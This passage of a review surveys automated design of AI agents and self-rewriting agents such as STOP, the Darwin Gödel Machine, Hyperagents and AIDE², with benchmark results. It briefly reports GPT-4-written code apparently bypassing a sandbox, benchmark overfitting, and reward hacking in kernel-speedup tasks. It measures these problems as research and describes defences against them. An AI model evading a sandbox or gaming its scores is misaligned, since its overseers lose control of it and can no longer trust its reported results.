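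Xu and colleagues tested this with ACE, an agent that keeps its lessons in a "playbook" and revises it after each task. In all six games, ACE did better on new tasks of the same difficulty after learning than before. But in four of the games, it scored lower when it repeated earlier tasks than it had on its first attempt. Some of these drops were very small and may be due to chance. The results still suggest that a system should retest old tasks after adding a lesson, which neither ReasoningBank nor EvoSkill does systematically. *EvoGuard* (2026) addresses the same kind of degradation in agents that revise their skills while they work.

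## Search over whole agent designs

Improving an agent's prompt or adding a skill leaves the rest of the agent as its developers built it. If the agent answers every question with a single model call, searching over prompts cannot add a second call to check the first. Hu and colleagues make this point about Promptbreeder, which changes only the text of prompts and so cannot change an agent's workflow.

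Researchers have therefore widened the search space. In *ADIAS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) sort earlier systems into three levels. Prompt-level search, as in DSPy or GEPA, keeps the agent's structure fixed. Architecture-level search can also change how ready-made parts fit together. Full-code search can rewrite the agent's whole program, including its memory, tools and control logic. Widening the space involves a trade-off. Ma and colleagues point out that a graph without loops is fairly easy to search but can't express "repeat until the tests pass." Code can express anything, but it is hard to tell which part of the program caused a failure.

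### ADAS: an agent that programs agents

Hu and colleagues called their new research area Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) and presented a method for it, Meta Agent Search, in which a language model called the "meta-agent" writes entire agents in Python code. A framework of under 100 lines handles routine operations such as calling a model, so the meta-agent only has to write one function that takes a task and returns an answer.

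The search begins with an archive of hand-designed agents and their scores. One agent reasons step by step before answering, and another has several copies of a model debate each other. In each round, the meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code. It reviews the design twice to make sure it is new. The program then tests the agent on validation tasks, and if the code crashes, the meta-agent can try up to five times to repair it. The new agent joins the archive with its score, even if the score is low.

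Keeping mediocre agents proved useful on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The best agent from one run wrote several solutions, collected criticism of them from simulated experts and revised them. Its feedback mechanism combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well at first.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarizes this loop as "sample, evaluate, iterate". That would also describe evolutionary search over network designs, but the meta-agent can read earlier designs and deliberately write a new one, while regularized evolution changed networks at random.

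Hu and colleagues ran a separate 30-round search for each of four kinds of task. GPT-4 wrote the agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The table gives test scores out of 100.

| Task | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt search (OPRO) | Meta Agent Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Math in several languages (MGSM) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
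| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains in reading and math are large, but those in the last two rows are close to the margin of error, about three points for each score. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked knowledge that many of these questions required and that no scaffold could supply.

The best math agent also outperformed the best hand-designed agent on GSM8K, a different set of math problems, by 69.5% to 43.6%. On MMLU, however, the math agents were no better than hand-designed ones. For ARC, Hu and colleagues chose which three agents to report by their scores on the 60 test questions, so the best agent's 13.7% with GPT-3.5 is probably too high (the best hand-designed agent scored 8.0%). With Claude Sonnet, which was not used to choose the agents, one of the three scored 48.3%, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent.

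### GPTSwarm: learning who passes text to whom

GPTSwarm, which Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues presented in 2024, treats a group of agents as a graph. A connection from one agent to another means the first agent's output goes into the second one's prompt. Five agents have 20 possible one-way connections, so there are about a million possible graphs, though some contain loops. GPTSwarm searches these graphs with REINFORCE, the rule Zoph and Le used to train their controller.

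*Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) sets out the mathematics of this kind of search. Each possible connection has a probability, and the list of these probabilities replaces the recurrent network that Zoph and Le needed to make one choice after another. The program draws several graphs, runs each on some tasks, and updates the probabilities by Zoph and Le's formula without the baseline. Suppose one connection has a probability of 0.5. Two of four graphs include it and score 0.8 and 0.7, while the two without it score 0.6 and 0.5. At this probability, the derivative of log P in the formula is +2 for a graph with the connection and −2 for one without it. The formula gives (1.6 + 1.4 − 1.2 − 1.0)/4 = 0.2, which is positive, so the connection becomes more likely.

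*The Society of HiveMind* (2025) describes a similar system that does subtract a baseline and learns faster as a result. The paper repeats a test from GPTSwarm in which some agents deliberately give bad answers. Groups with unoptimized connections mostly did 10 to 15% worse, while groups with learned connections did about as well as before.

Learned connections seem to help less when all the agents cooperate. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) reports that GPTSwarm's search mainly saved computation by removing connections from a fully connected graph, and that prompt search improved answer quality more.

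GPTSwarm's learning rule, REINFORCE, clearly comes from reinforcement learning. It didn't necessarily come through network design, because it was a standard method long before Zoph and Le used it to design networks.

### AFlow: a tree of workflows

*AFlow* (2024) uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses to choose its moves. Each node in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow (a program that chains several model calls) rather than a board position, and each branch is a revision of that workflow. Because every workflow is complete, AFlow can score each node by running it.

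In each round, AFlow selects an earlier workflow, has a language model revise it and tests the result. It records in a tree which revisions of each workflow helped and which did not, so the model can use these results when it revises that workflow again. Any round may also start again from a blank template, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one line of revisions.

People supply the building blocks of AFlow's search space, as they do in cell-based network design. *A²Flow* (2025) lists some of these "operators", including Review, Revise and Ensemble, which produces one answer from several attempts. The operators make good workflows easier to find, but they also build part of the solution into the search space.

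The search cost is modest for small tasks. In *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), one AFlow search with up to 20 rounds cost about 44 US dollars.

AFlow explicitly describes its search method as tree search. Elsken and colleagues' 2018 survey mentions two teams that had already used tree search to design neural networks.

### MaAS and AgentSquare: a supernet and a surrogate

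Researchers call a large network with shared weights, like the one in ENAS, a supernet. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025) presents MaAS, which builds an agent version of a supernet from operators like AFlow's. For each question, a controller network picks operators layer by layer, based on the question and its earlier picks. It stops when it picks an "exit" operator or reaches the maximum depth. The resulting design answers the question. MaAS then uses the design's score to adjust the controller, and uses written criticism, as in TextGrad, to revise the operators.

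A revised operator stays in the supernet, so later designs use it too, much as ENAS candidates share weights. But ENAS discards its supernet once it has found a good network, while MaAS keeps its own and draws a new design for every question, so harder questions can get longer designs.

*AgentSquare* (2024) divides an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. With ten versions of each, there would be 10,000 possible agents. The search evolves new modules and recombines old ones, and it saves money by predicting how well a new agent will do before testing it. The predictor is a language model given earlier agents and their scores, and it serves the same purpose as the surrogate model in Bayesian optimization.

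MaAS takes the terms "supernet", "controller" and "architecture search" from neural network design, and AgentSquare calls its predictor a "surrogate model", as AutoML researchers do. Terms this specific were probably borrowed, but they are weaker evidence than the network design survey that Hu and colleagues cite when they define ADAS. Ma and colleagues write that the success of AutoML inspired the recent work on automating agent design, and they cite a standard AutoML book. This is direct evidence that AutoML influenced their own system, JudgeFlow, and secondhand evidence that it influenced the others.

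Ma and colleagues also compared these systems on four math and coding benchmarks, using GPT-4o mini. MaAS averaged 79.4%, AFlow 78.7%, GPTSwarm 75.9% and ADAS 73.2%. GPT-4o mini answering directly averaged 74.3%. ADAS has the largest search space of the four and scored lowest, so a search that can in principle find any agent may still fail to find a good one.

### Where the comparison with network design breaks down

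The table matches the main devices.

| Part of the search | Network design | Agent design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search space | Operations and connections within a network | Connections between agents (GPTSwarm) |
| Search space | Cells built from operations that people chose | Operators (AFlow, MaAS) or modules (AgentSquare) |
| Search space | Learning algorithms written as code (AutoML-Zero) | Agents written as code (ADAS) |
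| Search method | REINFORCE | REINFORCE (GPTSwarm) |
| Search method | Evolution by random changes | Evolution and recombination of modules (AgentSquare) |
| Search method | Supernet with shared weights | Supernet with shared operators (MaAS) |
| Evaluation method | Accuracy on images after training | Score on validation tasks, without training |
| Evaluation method | Cheaper estimate of accuracy | Prediction by a language model (AgentSquare) |

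The evaluation rows don't show that scores are often much noisier in agent searches. Zoph and Le scored each network on 5,000 images. At 95% accuracy, the choice of images typically shifts such a score by about 0.3 percentage points. Many agent searches use fewer than 100 tasks, and an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent succeeds in 75% of 178 attempts, the typical error in its score is about three percentage points, which is as large as many of the gains that the searches report.

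More attempts would reduce the noise but take a lot of computation. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 240 attempts to score each candidate in a search for agents that do legal work. Each attempt used about 2.4 million tokens (words or parts of words), so one score required nearly 600 million tokens.

The parts of an agent are also less interchangeable than the parts of a network. When a search swaps one network layer for another, training adjusts the weights around it. In most agent searches the model's weights stay fixed, so nothing adapts the other parts to the new one. DARTS could also mix two operations in proportions of 67% and 24%, but there is no sensible way to mix an agent's tools like this.

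In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how parts of a scaffold work together. Their search had changed four parts of a coding agent, and they put each changed part into the original agent on its own.

| Version of the agent | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| New memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| New tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
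| New middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| New system prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

Middleware is code that runs between the model's steps, for example to require a final check. The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the complete agent gained only 7.3. On hard tasks, it did ten points worse than the version with only the new memory. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts required similar checks at the end of a task, so the complete agent wasted steps repeating them. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with two-step programs had found no such interaction between prompts. Scaffolds that act over dozens of steps may create more opportunities for parts to interfere.

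### Meta-Harness: reading everything

ADAS showed its meta-agent the code and scores of earlier agents, but not the records of their runs. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives its proposer, the coding agent Claude Code, a folder with the code, scores and full run records of every earlier candidate. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of records, far too many for a prompt, so the proposer searches the files and opens those it needs. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round.

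Meta-Harness can rewrite the whole scaffold, which in these experiments was a single Python file. It has no rule for choosing a parent and no threshold for keeping a candidate. Every scaffold that runs stays in a folder, and at the end the search returns those that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and cost.

The run records made a large difference in a test on text classification. When the proposer had only code and scores, its best candidate reached 41.3% accuracy. Adding written summaries of the runs did not help (38.7%), but with the full records the best candidate reached 56.7%. On new test questions, the selected scaffold scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the agent that keeps its lessons in a playbook. Most of that gain came from a dataset of Chinese criminal cases.

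For coding, Lee and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. In early rounds, two candidates that each combined a repair to the program with a new prompt did worse than the original. The proposer identified the shared prompt change, tested the repairs without it, and later switched to a safer addition, which produced the best candidate. With Claude Opus 4.6, that candidate solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-designed scaffold from which the search had started. But the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test, so a gain of this size is weak evidence of a generally better agent.

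Lee and colleagues place their work in the tradition of meta-learning and cite ADAS, but only in their discussion of related work.

### Agentic Harness Engineering: edits with predictions

Lin and colleagues' system, AHE, starts with a coding agent whose only tool runs commands. After each round, a "debugger" agent reads the records and writes a report on each task and an overview. A second agent reads these reports, checks the original records if necessary, and edits the scaffold. The scaffold's parts are in separate files of seven types, including tool code, middleware, skills and long-term memory. The editing agent can't change the tests, the model or its reasoning budget, so it can raise the score only by changing the scaffold.

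Each edit comes with a prediction of which failed tasks it will fix and which solved tasks it might break. AHE checks the prediction against the next round's results and undoes edits that didn't work. Like the success-story algorithm, AHE accepts a change provisionally and checks it later, but it can also revert one file without undoing every later change.

AHE predicted repairs much better than damage. About 34% of the tasks it predicted it would fix did change from failure to success, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, compared with 5% for random guesses. An agent that reads failure reports learns much more about what went wrong than about what currently works and why.

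After ten rounds, the share of solved tasks on Terminal-Bench 2 had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. Here too, the search and the final score used the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the new scaffold solved only two more bugs than the original (75.6% compared with 75.2%) but used 12% fewer tokens.

Jiang and colleagues' ADIAS organizes its records around recurring failures instead of candidates. It counts a failure as fixed only after two evaluations in a row without it. Each revision may change at most three parts of the scaffold, which makes it easier to tell what helped.

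### RRSI: discouraging edits that fit one benchmark

Xia and colleagues designed RRSI ("regularized recursive self-improvement") to prevent the overfitting that is common in such searches. Regularization methods keep a model simple so that it doesn't merely fit its training data. In RRSI, a language model reads an analysis of recent failures and a history of all earlier edits with their effects on score and cost. It may change any part of the scaffold, but several rules restrict how much it changes at once and what the search keeps.

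In the coding experiment, the maximum number of edits a candidate can combine falls from four at the start to one at the end. Smaller changes leave less room to fit the quirks of particular tasks, and make it easier to tell which edit caused which effect.

To catch leaks, a critic reads the changed code before any test and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark.

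Xia and colleagues first tested the unchanged agent repeatedly to measure how much its score varied by chance. A candidate agent may score below the best so far by no more than that amount. In the coding experiment, which allowed two attempts at each of 89 tasks, the margin was three successes.

A candidate whose gain exceeds the noise may use 10% more tokens, plus 25% for each additional success, so seven more successes allow an increase of up to 185%. In the coding experiment, a smaller gain does not count, so the candidate has to use fewer tokens or introduce a new type of component.

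The search marks a part of the scaffold for deletion if no edit to it has raised the score in several rounds.

Two candidates from the first coding round show the effect. Both added a reminder to check the work before finishing. One gained seven successes, and RRSI kept it. The other gained three and used 26% more tokens, so RRSI rejected it. The critic mattered less in this experiment. It rejected only one of 38 candidates, because the edit changed a different part from the one declared, not because of a leak.

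Xia and colleagues compare their rules to standard penalties in machine learning, for which they cite textbooks. The limit on edits, for example, resembles a penalty on the number of nonzero weights. They call the comparison an analogy because RRSI doesn't minimize any such penalty. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a similar transfer in SkillEvoReg, which hides random parts of a skill while the agent works. This adapts dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training.

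In the main comparison, Xia and colleagues ran several searches on 120 legal tasks, each with Claude Opus 4.8 and the same number of candidates. They tested the resulting designs on 40 other legal tasks and three benchmarks of other professional work.

| Scaffold | Legal tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
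| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI without its rules | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

RRSI gained least on the tasks used in the search and most on the other benchmarks. A second run gave almost the same average, 43.7. The comparison with the version without rules is the most informative because that version otherwise worked the same way as RRSI.

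The finished scaffolds suggest why. Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that closely followed the legal benchmark's grading scheme. The method named no task, so a search for leaked answers would have found nothing. RRSI kept only four of 32 candidate edits. One checks whether the finished file omits values from the source documents, which is useful in almost any office job.

RRSI's agent also used 2.4 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.6 million for the original, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, use equal budgets to test whether extra computation explains AHE's gains. Despite its name, RRSI is not recursive by the definition used here, because people wrote its search rules and the search cannot change them.

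## Agents that rewrite their own code

In ADAS and most of the other searches in the last section, one agent designs or edits other agents but never changes itself. In other systems, the new agents take over some of the work of producing the next ones.

Liu and colleagues write the general process as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is whatever the process changes, Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, meaning everything that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. A fixed optimizer uses the same I at every step, whereas a self-rewriting system also changes part of I at step k and uses the changed version at step k + 1.

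Restoring the original improver at every step distinguishes ADAS from a self-rewriting system. ADAS would run exactly as before, while the self-rewriting system would become a different search. If that search did worse, this would be evidence that the rewritten improvers were better than the original.

These agents differ in how much of their own code they may edit. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, studied the effect of such permissions using tiny programs that combine eight inputs through seven operators, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. A repair agent that may change only the four operators next to the inputs can reach 81 different programs, while one that may change all seven can reach 2,187. Trying candidates one after another took an average of 41 checks in the smaller space and 1,094 in the larger one. Using each failed check to rule out other candidates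 reduced the averages to 5.6 and 10.4, but did not change which programs the agent could reach.

### STOP: an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program they called an improver. It takes a solution to some task (itself a program), a function that scores solutions, and a language model L. It prompts the model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since an improver is also a program, it can work on itself:

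Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The function û scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. In each round, the current improver therefore searches for a version of itself that is better at improving other programs.

The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten zeros and ones, labeled by whether a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the true labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first one to three rounds, but it fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed a strategy, such as replacing random pieces of text, that did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver.

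Many of the improvers that GPT-4 wrote used older search methods, including genetic algorithms and bandit rules, which it had presumably learned from its training text. Zelikman and colleagues took one improver that had done well after four rounds and tested it on five other tasks. The table gives scores in percent.

| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
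| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfying random logic formulas | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Splitting a network to cut the most links | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |

This is good evidence that one round of rewriting can produce a better improver, the first requirement (R1) of Luo and colleagues' test. It is less clear whether the better improver was also better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues point out that skill at the tasks doesn't guarantee this. A baseline in which the seed improver made every revision could have tested this, but they didn't include one. They don't call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same.

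The experiments also showed why a self-rewriting system needs a scoring program it can't influence. One improver returned its predictions in an unexpected array shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. In a separate test, 0.42% of GPT-4's 10,000 revisions appeared to bypass a sandbox, which restricts what generated code can do. Adding a warning did not reduce the rate.

### Gödel Agent and the Self-Improving Coding Agent

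STOP keeps the improver separate from the solutions it improves, while Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues presented in 2024, uses one program for both. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the agent reads its current code, tries its task to see how well it does, has a language model write changes, and then calls its decision procedure again. The changes are "monkey patches", which replace functions in a program while it runs. They can also alter the decision procedure, so the next round may choose its changes differently.

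An agent may get better at its task without getting better at editing itself. If the task is arithmetic, a better way of checking sums won't help the agent rewrite its Python code. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison presented in 2025, mostly avoids this problem because its task is programming. The agent may edit its entire codebase. After each round of benchmark tests, the best version so far makes the next edit. One of its sub-agents studies the archive of earlier versions and proposes an improvement, another writes the code, and the system verifies the change.

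### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of all working agents and, like GEPA, doesn't always build on the best one. A new agent is kept if it runs and can still edit code, without the proof that the original Gödel machine required. Its benchmark scores then influence how often the system builds on it.

The archive starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

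1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the records of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent, first on ten tasks and then on more if it does well, and adds it to the archive.

The choice of parent favors agents with high scores and few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the formula for a similar rule, in which an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

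w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) · 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score, n is the number of working children it has, and m is the average score of the three best agents. If m is 0.45, an agent with a score of 0.50 and five children has a weight of about 0.10, while one with a score of 0.35 and no children has a weight of about 0.27. The system would pick the lower-scoring agent more than twice as often.

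After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best agent could view files by line range and replace exact pieces of text, whereas the original could only view or overwrite whole files. It also made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best, which uses more computation.

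A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. The agent from the SWE-bench search also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. These results make it unlikely that the improvements only work on one benchmark or with one model.

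Zhang and colleagues also ran the check described above by having the original agent make every edit. Scores rose at first but soon leveled off, and the full system did better on both benchmarks. This suggests that the rewritten agents were better than the original at rewriting code. A version without an archive, which always edited its latest working agent, also did worse than the full system. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed the best agent.

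*Darwin Gödel Machine* points out that Python can express any computable process. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) qualifies this by noting that the system can change its code and archive, but its language model, tasks and test feedback stay fixed. As long as they do, a single fixed program with the same resources could in principle simulate the whole process, including every edit to the improver. Self-rewriting can make good solutions easier to find, but it doesn't extend what the system could compute.

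### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues presented in 2025, scores an agent using a measure called clade metaproductivity. This measure combines the results of the agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade.

Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks, and its three children solve 42, 43 and 45. Agent B solves 40, and its three children solve 49, 52 and 55. Because A and B have the same number of children, the Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to build on A, which has the higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to build on B because it measures how well an agent's descendants perform. Ren and colleagues describe this measure as a guide toward the ideal of the original Gödel machine, in which each rewrite takes all its later consequences into account.

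The measure is better suited to recursive self-improvement than a benchmark score because it rewards agents that produce good successors. The success-story algorithm similarly credits a change with the later rewards it makes possible, and Schmidhuber co-wrote the papers on both methods. The drawback is that a new agent has no descendants, so the system must use computation to produce and test some before it can judge the agent this way.

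### Hyperagents: editing the part that proposes edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents write the code for each change, but a fixed procedure that people designed for coding determines what to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent's initial prompt is only an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The meta agent cannot change the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

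This made little difference for coding. Hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Zhang and colleagues then tried two tasks where skill at the task doesn't necessarily help with editing code. The first was predicting whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper, and the second was writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to move.

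In the robot task, the robot had to walk forward during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its torso as high as possible. Rewarding height directly teaches the robot to stand tall, but the best hyperagents wrote rewards that taught it to jump, which gets the torso higher.

The table gives the median test score from five runs of 100 rounds each, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

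| System | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 (0.00–0.51) | 0.00 (0.00–0.09) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 (0.57–0.65) | 0.35 (0.31–0.39) |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent makes every edit | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) | 0.21 (0.18–0.35) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 (0.00–0.56) | 0.12 (0.00–0.35) |
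| Hyperagents | 0.71 (0.59–0.75) | 0.37 (0.36–0.44) |

Hyperagents did significantly better than every other version except the one people had adapted by hand, where the difference could be due to chance.

The zeros for predicting acceptance make the gains look larger than they are. The starting agent scored zero only because the scoring program couldn't parse its answers, and a coin flip would be right about half the time. Much of the rise to 0.71 therefore came from fixing the output format, which the other versions often failed to do.

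### Measuring an improver: improvement@k

Zhang and colleagues introduced improvement@k, or imp@k, to measure how well a meta agent improves task agents. They give the meta agent a starting task agent and let it produce up to k new ones. The meta agent can't change itself during the test, so the result depends only on the skill it already has.

imp@k = test score of the best task agent − test score of the starting task agent

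They pick the agent with the best score on validation tasks. The limit k applies to the number of attempts, not the computation each one uses.

The team tested hyperagents that had developed while working on paper acceptance and robots on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad math problems. They also transferred each part of a hyperagent alone to see which part mattered. The table gives median imp@50, again with 95% confidence intervals.

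| | Original meta agent | Transferred meta agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original task agent | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) | 0.62 (0.55–0.66) |
| Transferred task agent | 0.10 (0.00–0.56) | 0.63 (0.54–0.63) |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The hyperagents had added code to record each version's score, as well as a memory of lessons about earlier versions. According to one note, version 55 was the most accurate at predicting acceptance but too harsh, version 64 was more balanced, and the next version should combine their strengths. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of zero on the new task.

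This is the clearest evidence among these systems that an improver got better at improving. But the grading agent started at zero because of its output format, a fault the transferred meta agents had already encountered in the acceptance-prediction task. A meta agent that had only learned to check the format could gain a good part of the 0.62, since random guessing among the four possible grades would be right a quarter of the time. A better test would start from a task agent whose answers the scoring program can already read.

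Zhang and colleagues tried starting from an existing hand-designed grader. Over 200 rounds, a hyperagent with a transferred meta agent improved the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. But they didn't run the original meta agent on the same grader, so the result doesn't show what the transfer contributed.

The evidence that such gains build on each other is weaker. When hyperagents could keep changing their meta agents for 200 rounds, those with transferred experience reached 0.64 on math grading and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not significant. Transferred experience gave a large head start while the meta agents were frozen, but hyperagents without it largely caught up once their meta agents could change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

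### AIDE²: one search inside another

The company Weco AI built AIDE² to improve agents that do AI research tasks, such as training a model to higher accuracy. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, published in September 2026, describes two loops that follow the same formula.

Inner loop: xᵢ = a(x₍<ᵢ₎, r(x₍<ᵢ₎))

Outer loop: aₖ = b(a₍<ₖ₎, g(a₍<ₖ₎))

In the inner loop, agent a looks at its earlier solutions to a task and their scores, then writes the next solution. In the outer loop, agent b looks at earlier versions of agent a and their grades, then writes the next version. Each step of the outer loop includes complete research runs by the new version of agent a on every task.

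The starting agent, AIDE₀, builds a tree of solutions. At each step, it can draft a new solution, repair a faulty one or refine the one with the best score. The tasks cover machine learning, algorithmic contest problems and the design of scaffolds for other agents. Each agent gets the same budget per task, which covers both the model and the computers that run its solutions, so it can't raise its grade simply by spending more.

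The two loops use different scores. While an agent works on a task, it sees only a public score. When it finishes, it picks one solution, which is graded on hidden data. Weco keeps a new version of the agent only if its average hidden score beats that of the best version so far. About a quarter of the rejected versions had beaten the best version on the public scores, so selecting by those scores would probably have wrongly kept many of them.

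The main run lasted eight days and produced 100 candidates, including AIDE₀. The outer loop accepted seven rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The final agent, AIDE₈₅, now divides its effort among five approaches, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", instead of refining only the leading solution. It chooses among them using UCB1, a bandit rule that favors options with good results or few trials. Every five steps, it also develops the best solution with a different approach. AIDE₀ put its full history into the prompts, while AIDE₈₅ uses short summaries. By the end of a run, its prompts are typically 7 to 50 times shorter, which saves money that can pay for more attempts.

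Some of the changes had less to do with research skill. One was a rule against picking solutions with lucky scores, but it never changed a choice when Weco replayed it on later runs. Another repaired a scoring program that failed a whole task when a single test case crashed. This repair was reasonable, but some of the rise in the grade may have come from better scoring instead of better solutions.

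### Results on new tasks

The hidden scores had determined which agents were kept, so Weco also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the run. The table gives average scores with standard errors; higher scores are better.

| Agent | ALE-Bench, contest problems | MLE-Bench, machine learning contests | FML-Bench, machine learning research | WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
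| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇, best after half the run | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅, final agent | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

AIDE₈₅ improved on AIDE₀ everywhere. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear on ALE-Bench but close to the margin of error on MLE-Bench, and the two are tied on FML-Bench. The weather result comes from three runs on one task. Both discovered agents found the same kind of improvement in every run, while AIDE₀ and the human-built agent came close to it at most once each. Most of the gains had already appeared by AIDE₄₇, with a clear further gain only on ALE-Bench.

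The agents also became less prone to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it should measure. Weco had them speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and tested each kernel first in isolation and then inside a real training program. A kernel counted as a hack if it crashed in the training program or kept less than half of its speedup from the isolated test. The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. With only 38 cases, AIDE₈₅'s lead over the human-built agent amounts to about three cases. Weco didn't determine which rewrite caused the drop, but one possible cause is a reminder in AIDE₈₅'s prompts that hidden data will decide the final score.

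### Is AIDE² recursive?

During the eight-day run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next edit but was never used to make the edits. Restoring the original improver at every step would therefore have changed nothing. By the definition used here, a fixed optimizer was improving another agent of similar design, much as one copy of ParamILS had tuned another.

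Weco then ran what it calls an ignition test, in which a discovered agent does the rewriting. AIDE₄₇ and the human-built agent each ran the outer loop three times for 50 steps, and every run started with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve. The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Grades came close to their final level after about 20 steps with AIDE₄₇ and about 40 with the human-built agent, but Weco considers three runs each too few to conclude that AIDE₄₇ was faster.

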